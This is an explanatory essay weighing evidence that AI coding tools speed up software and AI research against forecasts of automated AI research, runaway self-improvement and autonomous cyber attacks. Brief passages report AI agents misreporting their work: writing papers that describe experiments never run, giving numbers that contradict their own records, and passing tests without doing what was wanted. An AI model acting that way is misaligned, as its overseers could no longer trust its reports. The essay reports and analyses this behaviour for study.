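# Does AI coding assistance speed up real work enough to support forecasts of automation?

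## What the studies measure and what the forecasts need

AI coding tools use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write computer programs or help people write them. A coding assistant completes lines, answers questions or makes changes on request while a person does the programming. A coding agent carries out a whole task itself, running commands and editing files, and a person directs or checks it. Researchers have been trying for several years to measure how these tools affect programmers' work, and their results range from a slowdown to a doubling of output.

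People have since cited those results in debates about whether AI will speed up the research that produces better AI, and whether it can carry out cyber attacks without a human operator. How relevant the results are depends on what each study measured and what each forecast claims.

### How a change reaches users

Most programming consists of changing existing code. A developer reads the relevant part, decides what to change, writes the change and saves it in steps called commits. Automated tests then check that the new code works and that nothing else has broken. Next the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can examine. A reviewer comments, asks for corrections, and approves or rejects the pull request. Once approved, it can be merged into the shared code. Users get the changes when the team puts out a release. The team then maintains the code, often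 for years, by fixing faults, adapting the code to new needs and sometimes reverting a change, which means taking it out again.

Studies time different parts of this path. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. It measured the time from each pull request's first commit to its merge or closure, and the time from its first human review to its merge or closure. Neither measure includes the thinking before the first commit or the upkeep after the merge.

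Saving time on writing code can add work at later stages. When code is easier to generate, developers generate more of it, and somebody has to check, integrate and maintain the extra code. For that reason, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that cheaper code does not automatically mean cheaper software. The extra work would show up in the review burden (the work of checking proposed code, per reviewer or per change) or in maintainability (how easily later developers can understand, correct and extend the code). An experiment that stops timing when the programmer declares a task finished does not measure either.

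### From line completion to agents

The tools changed several times while researchers were studying them. The code-hosting company GitHub previewed its Copilot assistant in 2021. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) dates the move towards broad adoption from Copilot's general release in June 2022. At that stage, Copilot suggested the next line or few lines as the programmer typed.

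OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other chatbots followed, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude (*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, 2025). Programmers could now describe a problem in ordinary words, but they still had to copy the answer from the chat window into their own files and check whether it ran.

Agents took over that step. They inspect a project, edit its files, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) begins its list of agents with Devin (March 2024) and includes Claude Code (February 2025) and OpenAI's Codex (spring 2025). In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang divide agents into interactive and autonomous ones, and find that coding activity rose again with each generation.

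The date of a study therefore matters a good deal, because a result from 2022 concerns a tool that completed lines of code. Agents also make measurement harder. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that some developers struggled to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent ran.

### Four quantities under one name

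Researchers use "productivity" to mean many different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed the literature and counted 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, with a single study typically using five. For the forecasts, we need to distinguish four quantities.

Time per task is how long a person takes to finish a defined piece of work. The number of changes produced means the number of commits or pull requests, which companies can get from their records. That number can rise because people work faster, work longer hours, split their work into smaller pieces, or have an agent make changes that nobody would have bothered to make before.

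Releases, new apps and downloads measure a later stage, when software reaches users, and their trends can differ considerably from the trend in code changes. According to MIT Sloan's summary, Demirer and colleagues estimated that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, which led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

The value of the work is the hardest to measure. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) defined value by what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and asked about it separately from speed. Gains in speed can overstate gains in value when people use AI to quickly do extra tasks that were hardly worth doing.

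Suppose a developer used to spend a day on one important repair. With AI, the repair takes half a day, and the developer spends the other half building a dashboard that nobody uses. Time per task has halved and the number of changes has doubled, but the value of the day's work is about the same.

### Turning percentages into speed-up factors

Published figures come in different forms, but they can be compared by converting each to a speed-up factor, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A factor below 1 means the task takes longer with AI.

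| Reported result | Calculation | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| 55.8% less time per task | 1 ÷ 0.442 | 2.26 |
| 18% less time per task | 1 ÷ 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 19% more time per task | 1 ÷ 1.19 | 0.84 |
| 26% more tasks in the same time | 1.26 ÷ 1 | 1.26 |

The 55.8% figure comes from an early experiment with Copilot, and the 26% figure from trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes both. The 19% and 18% figures come from two METR trials in 2025.

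Mistakes in reporting and reading these figures are common. *Engineering Signals* reports the Copilot result as a "55.8% productivity increase", but 55.8% is the reduction in time, and someone who needs only 44.2% of the time does 126% more work in the same period. METR writes its later result as a speedup of "-18%", where the minus sign means less time, so a careless reader could mistake the gain for a loss.

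Margins of error need converting too. METR's range for that result, from 38% less time to 9% more, becomes a speedup factor from 1.61 to 0.92.

The 1.26 in the last row of the table is a true speed-up only if the tasks stayed the same size and people worked the same hours. Field experiments of that kind counted completed tasks and did not time them, as *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) points out. Economists' papers often also use log points, where a coefficient *b* multiplies the outcome by *e* to the power *b*. An estimate of 0.54 in He and colleagues' paper thus means 1.72 times as many pull requests.

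### How researchers isolate the effect of AI

A randomized trial randomly assigns people or tasks to work with or without AI, so that on average the two groups differ in nothing else. METR asked developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The difference in average time between the two groups is an estimate of AI's effect on how long the work takes. The drawback is that people have to agree to do some of their work without AI.

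Once a company has given everyone the tools, researchers usually fall back on difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people who adopt a tool with the change among people who don't over the same months. If adopters go from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the others go from 20 to 24, the method attributes 6 of the extra 10 to the tool. A version used by He and colleagues lines developers up by the month each started using the tool. The method depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that without AI, the adopters would have changed just as the others did. This assumption fails if, for example, the keenest developers take up AI and start working longer hours in the same month.

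A selection effect arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out, and it can bias an estimate in either direction. In METR's later trial, between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the largest time savings. At He and colleagues' company, early adopters were already producing far more pull requests than their coworkers before they used the tools, so a plain comparison of users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect.

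### Amdahl's law

Even a perfectly measured coding speed-up applies only to coding. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in a discussion of parallel computing, gives the effect on a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a ten-hour job includes five hours of coding. If coding becomes 8 times faster and the rest stays fixed, the coding takes 0.625 hours and the whole job takes 5.625 hours, making it 1.78 times faster. Even instant coding would leave five hours of other work, so faster coding alone can't make this job more than twice as fast.

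The law assumes that people will keep needing the same mix of work, but they may not. A researcher who can produce code faster might run ten quick experiments instead of one carefully chosen one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied a standard economic model in which code can partly replace other work. If coding is again half the job and becomes 8 times faster, this model gives an overall speedup of 2.83 times, compared with 1.78 under the law. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about how far code can replace a researcher's other work.

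### What the two forecasts require

According to *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), leading AI companies already use AI systems in their research, and some observers take this as evidence that fully automated AI research is on its way. Two factors matter here. The researcher speed-up is how much AI multiplies a researcher's total effective output, across coding and all other work. The acceleration of AI progress is how much faster AI systems improve than they did before AI contributed much to building them.

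Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, bases its threshold on the acceleration of progress. The threshold is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old rate, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power, the threshold year would bring an 81-fold gain. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reworded the policy because the earlier text could also be read as doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher threshold for its top category. A new generation of models must take one fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and that pace must last several months.

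Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress also depends on the computing power used for training, so if that grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both people and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the researcher speed-up has to be the square of that 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Kwa gives people slightly more weight and gets about 3.5 times. If coding is half the job, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from faster coding to 2 times, which is below both estimates.

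Both companies also recognise a different route, in which AI does the research itself. For Anthropic, this means models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. According to METR (2026), agents currently outperform humans on small budgets but do worse on large ones, and by many definitions AI research is automated once humans no longer do better on large budgets.

Part of this forecast is now a claim about the present. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed from current ones (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had appeared five days earlier, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

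The forecast about automated offensive cyber operations concerns autonomy. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. The definition does not include a speed-up factor, so a tool that makes a human attacker three times faster does not meet it, but an agent that finishes the job by itself does, even if it is slow.

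### Three views of the evidence

Cotra represents the view that AI is already speeding up AI research dramatically, and that the pace of progress inside Anthropic shows it. Others think the measured gains are too small or too narrow to support forecasts of automation. They can cite Demirer and colleagues, who found that human bottlenecks absorb much of the gain between writing code and releasing it. A third view is that forecasts should rest on what AI does alone. Evaluators such as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes on its own half the time.

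## The view that AI is already speeding up AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how its staff use its model Claude to build the next Claude. The essay reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark write that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as with no AI.

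The essay also gives evidence about research itself. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

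Claude is less good at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a separate copy of Claude judged whether the researcher's next step or the model's was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

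Favaro and Clark don't think Claude's weakness at choosing research problems will hold up AI research for long. They argue that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They also argue that even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, researchers who only have to set the direction can each steer much more work.

Anthropic had an interest in presenting this view, since it was preparing to go public when the essay appeared, as Fortune (2026) noted. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some marketing in the essay and "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Anthropic also argues in the essay that the world should have the option of pausing AI development, which would be an unusual argument to make in marketing.

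### The feedback loop

Faster AI research matters to these forecasters mainly because it produces better AI, which can speed up research again. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into three steps. First, a more capable model adds research labour, both by helping people and by doing some of the work alone. Second, the extra labour raises total research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments. Third, the increased effort produces an even more capable model.

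New ideas tend to become harder to find, which works against the loop. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Cotra points out that when progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. AI then has to multiply researchers' output by a growing factor just to maintain the new pace. A tool that made every researcher four times as productive but never improved would produce a burst of progress that later faded.

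For the loop to speed up, each improvement in AI has to increase research effort by a larger factor than it increases the work needed for the next improvement. Suppose AI does all the research, a doubling in the quality of AI software doubles the research effort, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third takes under 7. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third takes almost 19. While people still do part of the research, doubling AI quality less than doubles the research effort, so it is harder for the loop to speed up.

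*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research institute Forethought, uses historical data to estimate that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, with effort approximated by the number of human researchers. In its model, that is enough for a fully automated loop of AI improving AI software to speed up even with a fixed stock of chips. This finding concerns what would happen after AI takes over the research, so it does not show whether today's coding tools have started the loop.

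### The multipliers in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The scenario includes a progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks OpenBrain would need without AI to make the progress in methods that it makes in one week with AI. The multiplier leaves out growth in the computing power used for training, so overall AI progress does not speed up by the same factor.

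The scenario puts the multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027. By then OpenBrain has AI programmers equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast. The authors thus assumed that this much coding would make methods improve only four times as fast, because other parts of the research would limit progress. The multiplier reaches about 50 in September 2027, after AI becomes better than people at the research itself.

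Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers could think of the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate had already slipped to 2028, and other authors' medians were later still. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

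### Forecasting from the coding speed-up

The group's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), replaced the story with a simulation. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally estimated the milestone's date by extending the trend in time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, after shortening his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cutting the horizon an Automated Coder would need (at 80% reliability) from three years to one.

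These dates depended heavily on whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, which is set by a parameter nobody can measure well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) showed that changing this parameter could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It suggested estimating the speed-up from AI directly.

The forecasters did so in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to the coding speed-up, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Their simple version assumes that the gain, which is the speed-up factor minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. If *s* is today's factor, *d* the doubling time in months, and coding counts as automated at a factor of 20, then:

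months until Automated Coder = *d* × log₂(19 ÷ (*s* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present factor of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Other starting values in the same formula give these dates:

| Coding speed-up factor in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | spring 2030 |
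| 1.2 | 5 months | spring 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | spring 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff's own estimate) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

Starting from a fourfold speed-up instead of a 4% gain brings the forecast date forward by only about two and a half years. Someone who distrusts Anthropic's survey and uses the lowest figure would therefore still forecast automated coding by 2030 with this method. The method assumes that the gain will keep doubling and that a 20-fold speed-up amounts to automation, and a trial of present-day tools can't confirm either assumption.

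### Their answer to the 2025 slowdown

The formula doubles the gain from AI, so it doesn't work if AI slows people down. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, which is a speed factor of 0.84 and therefore a negative gain. The forecasters have responded to this result in several ways.

People who hold this view accept the trial's finding that developers can believe they are faster when they are slower. Anthropic's essay cites METR's research in a footnote for this reason, and the company expects the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold estimate. Todd, who writes on AI trends, discounted the survey much more in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and preferred an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that researchers were producing about 1.6 times as much. That would make overall AI progress about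 1.2 times as fast, and the AI Futures Project's model then put the runaway phase about two years off.

Kokotajlo used METR's later trial to estimate the current speed-up. The trial gave speed-up factors of about 1.04 and 1.2 for two groups of developers. METR thought selection effects had made these figures too low, so Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as a rough lower bound.

Lifland and colleagues also argue that the trend can be right even if the level is wrong. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported factor rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Employees may well exaggerate, but unless they exaggerate much more than they used to, the gain (the factor minus 1) still doubled more than three times. For example, if they reported five times the true gain in both surveys, the true factor rose from 1.05 to 1.6, and the doubling time is unchanged. The argument fails if people misjudge their speed more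 as they hand over more of the work, which surveys alone can't rule out.

### The November revision

The people who had most discounted claims of a speed-up then seemed to have underestimated it. In an assessment of Anthropic published on November 5, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing such an acceleration for months, and he thought outsiders should have believed them sooner.

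Five days later, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. On that reading, progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in the summer it had been behind. In the August model, the chance of so much acceleration by November was less than 4%, even under Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

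The revision focuses on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

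To get a date from the new estimate, they used their old model and discarded every simulated future that did not match the estimate. When they kept only the futures with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Adding the requirement that the acceleration was already 1.2 in May moved the date later, because it meant a slower climb to 1.7 than in most of the other remaining futures.

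Simpler methods gave later dates:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated gave late 2027.
- Extending the gains that staff report gave mid-2028.

Much of the data comes from one company, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Lifland and colleagues also could not determine why their earlier model had missed the acceleration, and they warned that their hurriedly written post might contain modelling errors.

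### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the parts that Anthropic redacted. She starts from the overall pace of progress and works out how much faster researchers would have to be to produce it, so her argument does not depend on any trial of coding tools. She estimates that doubling the pace would at first require researchers to be 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises the figure to about 10 after several months at the higher pace, because the easiest ideas would be gone by then, and says it could be substantially higher or lower.

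Cotra imagines every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since large teams lose time to coordination. Anthropic staff informally report that they now work about 12 times as fast, and Cotra says this fits her estimate well. But the other forecasters discount self-reports of this sort, so the match is weaker support than it appears. If staff exaggerate as much as Greenblatt thought they did in the spring, the true speedup is well under 10 times.

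The next step is to assume that the acceleration compounds, which is why the resulting date is so soon. For example, suppose AI progress now runs at twice its old speed, and the speed doubles again each time AI advances by as much as it used to in a year. The first such advance takes six months, the next three months, and the one after that six weeks. However many follow, the total stays under 12 months. Cotra's own extrapolation, which she labels naive, also reaches superintelligence within a year.

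Besides the assumptions behind the figure of 4 to 9, Cotra assumes that extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. She also relies on METR's judgement that AI explains most of the current acceleration, but the reasons for that judgement are redacted.

### The replies

Many of the people who replied already took the danger seriously, and most of them moved toward her view. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) reads "naively" as an admission that the calculation is oversimplified, but still calls for an almost immediate halt to development. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he now expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027.

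Others accepted that AI was speeding up AI research but doubted the 2027 date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. If each speedup leads to further speedups, small errors in measuring the acceleration produce large errors in the predicted date.

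Davidson's reply addresses the compounding most directly. Davidson agrees that full automation of AI research now looks much closer, but treats whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards as a separate question. Recent experience strengthens the case for the first step of the loop, because a modest improvement in the models brought a large increase in research labour. It also counts against some economists' view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips, since Anthropic got roughly a doubling without its computing power growing any faster.

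A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, which Davidson always found the most plausible version of the objection. The benefits of some methods may also appear only in ever larger training runs, which would slow a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing. Davidson thinks the feedback loop could either continue or fade. If it fades, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and METR estimates that Anthropic is already at the bottom of that range.

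## The view that measured gains are too small or too narrow

Many people accept that AI helps programmers but doubt that it will soon automate AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). By "normal" they mean like electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt the product, and organizations then have to change around it. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* apply this to programming, where the language model is the invention, the AI code editor is the product, and individuals making simple apps are the early adopters.

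This view doesn't assume that AI will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had accepted their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and want to test claims that AI is automating AI research. They still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in its capabilities will.

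Applied to programming, the argument is that AI helps most with tasks whose results a computer can check. The work around those tasks, such as deciding what to build and making sure it is right, shrinks less, and organizations are slow to adapt to the part that got faster. Writing code much faster therefore improves results only modestly.

### Checkable and open-ended work

A task is checkable when a program can score the result, for example by running tests or timing how fast a model trains. An agent can then try many variations and keep the best, and developers can use the same score to train the next model. In open-ended work, someone has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and notice when an approach has failed. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and its performance on open-ended work.

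Their main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 one research question each. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits and full web access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

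The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their research judgement was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas early because of results on small or artificial datasets. The automated reviewer available to them never recommended acceptance, and they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures recurred.

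Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage, since the human authors had spent months on their questions and nobody tested what a skilled person could do in six days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

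Agents fell well short of human researchers in other tests too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

That test had a numerical score, however, so a lack of checkable results can't fully explain the failure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Such code is usually checkable too, because a test can show whether it gives the right output and how fast it runs. Novelty and complexity seem to matter as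 well as checkability.

These experiments also don't show that the gap is growing. That would require repeating the same open-ended test on successive models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. The closest thing so far is Anthropic's test of whether its models can improve on a researcher's wrong turns, in which newer models did better. Claude graded the results, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that judgement is improving too.

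The best reply to this step is Favaro and Clark's argument that most AI progress may not need open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to bring quick progress wherever there is a clear score, such as in making AI systems run more efficiently, but don't expect this to lead to explosive progress overall. Neither side has measured how far a company could get on checkable work alone. The distinction between open-ended and checkable work is also less reassuring about cyber attacks, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

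### The work around the code

The programmer Jay Kruer (2026) explains why specifying and checking a program can take more work than coding it. Kruer wrote *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* after AI's success on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Kruer considers a theorem the best case for an agent, because mathematicians have examined the statement for decades and a proof checker can confirm the proof. Most software starts from a vague request, so somebody has to state exactly what the program should do, or the agent may find a way to pass the tests without doing what the person wanted. Kruer's anecdotal figure for processor design is about three engineers writing specifications and checking designs for every one who designs.

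Checking also gets harder when bad work looks finished. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A scientist who delegated work to these agents would have to check every paper against the records. In software companies, similar work piles up in review queues.

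Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of a job suited to AI would bring only a small overall gain if hard bottlenecks remain. If AI makes 20% of a job a hundred times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.25 times as fast, compared with about 9 times as fast if AI speeds up 90% of it by the same factor.

People who expect rapid automation reply that the share of work suited to AI will keep growing. The pseudonymous blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that companies can pay people to record themselves doing whatever AI can't yet do, then train the next model on the recordings. That could work for reviewing code, where companies already have millions of examples. It is harder to see it working for choosing research problems, where good examples are rarer and it may take months to learn whether a choice was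 right. Still, the reply shows that the tasks AI can't do today are a poor basis for a long-range forecast.

### From faster tasks to company results

Economists have found that gains similarly shrink between individual tasks and whole companies. *Frontier Radar #2*, from the technology news site The Decoder, reviews their work. In survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, people who used generative AI saved an average of 5.4% of their working hours. The saving across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4%, from which the researchers derived a potential productivity gain of about 1.1%.

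Saved time may also have no measurable effect on other work, hours or pay. In a randomized experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, those who actively used an AI assistant spent about two hours less a week on email. The researchers found no clear sign that this time went into other tasks. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official records and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after chatbots arrived. They could largely rule out effects above 2%.

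Part of the apparent gain among programmers may be a matter of perception. Wittig and colleagues compared published studies and found that developers' opinions of AI assistants were mostly positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative findings.

These figures are limited evidence against the forecasts. Most come from people in many occupations using chatbots or early assistants, so we can infer little from them about coding agents at a company that builds AI. The Danish study measured pay and hours, which can stay the same even when a firm produces more. The average gain can also be small when gains are large in a few places, and a forecast about AI research requires large gains at only a few companies.

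### The productivity paradox

The computer is the best-known precedent for a useful technology with small measured effects. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses had been buying computers for decades, yet their output per hour grew only about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, roughly half the rate in the years after the Second World War. Growth then rose to nearly 3% a year until about 2004, before slowing again.

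Economists still disagree about how much of the delay was real and how much came from poor measurement. One explanation is that computers raised productivity only after companies had made other investments, which took time. Companies had to write custom software, redesign how orders and stock moved through the business, train staff and often give workers more authority over decisions. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 and found that the contribution of computers to output was up to five times as large when measured over five to seven years as over a single year.

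Factories went through something similar with electricity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The economic historian Paul David showed that the benefits grew once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the flow of work.

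AI shows early signs of following this pattern. A study of European firms, described by The Decoder, found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, and by more in companies that had already invested in software, data and training. But computers did raise productivity within about ten years of Solow's remark, so the history supports patience more than low expectations. On this account, early gains would be small whether or not AI eventually transforms the economy, so small gains today aren't evidence either way.

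### Whether the parallel fits AI companies

AI companies can avoid many of these delays. They build the tools, their staff are expert users, and they don't need customers' permission to change how they run experiments. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in about 15 months, whereas factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors.

METR's estimate suggests that faster coding has already had a large effect at Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic had commissioned the report. If the estimate is even roughly right, slow adoption in the wider economy is a weak reason to doubt faster progress inside an AI company, since both can happen at once.

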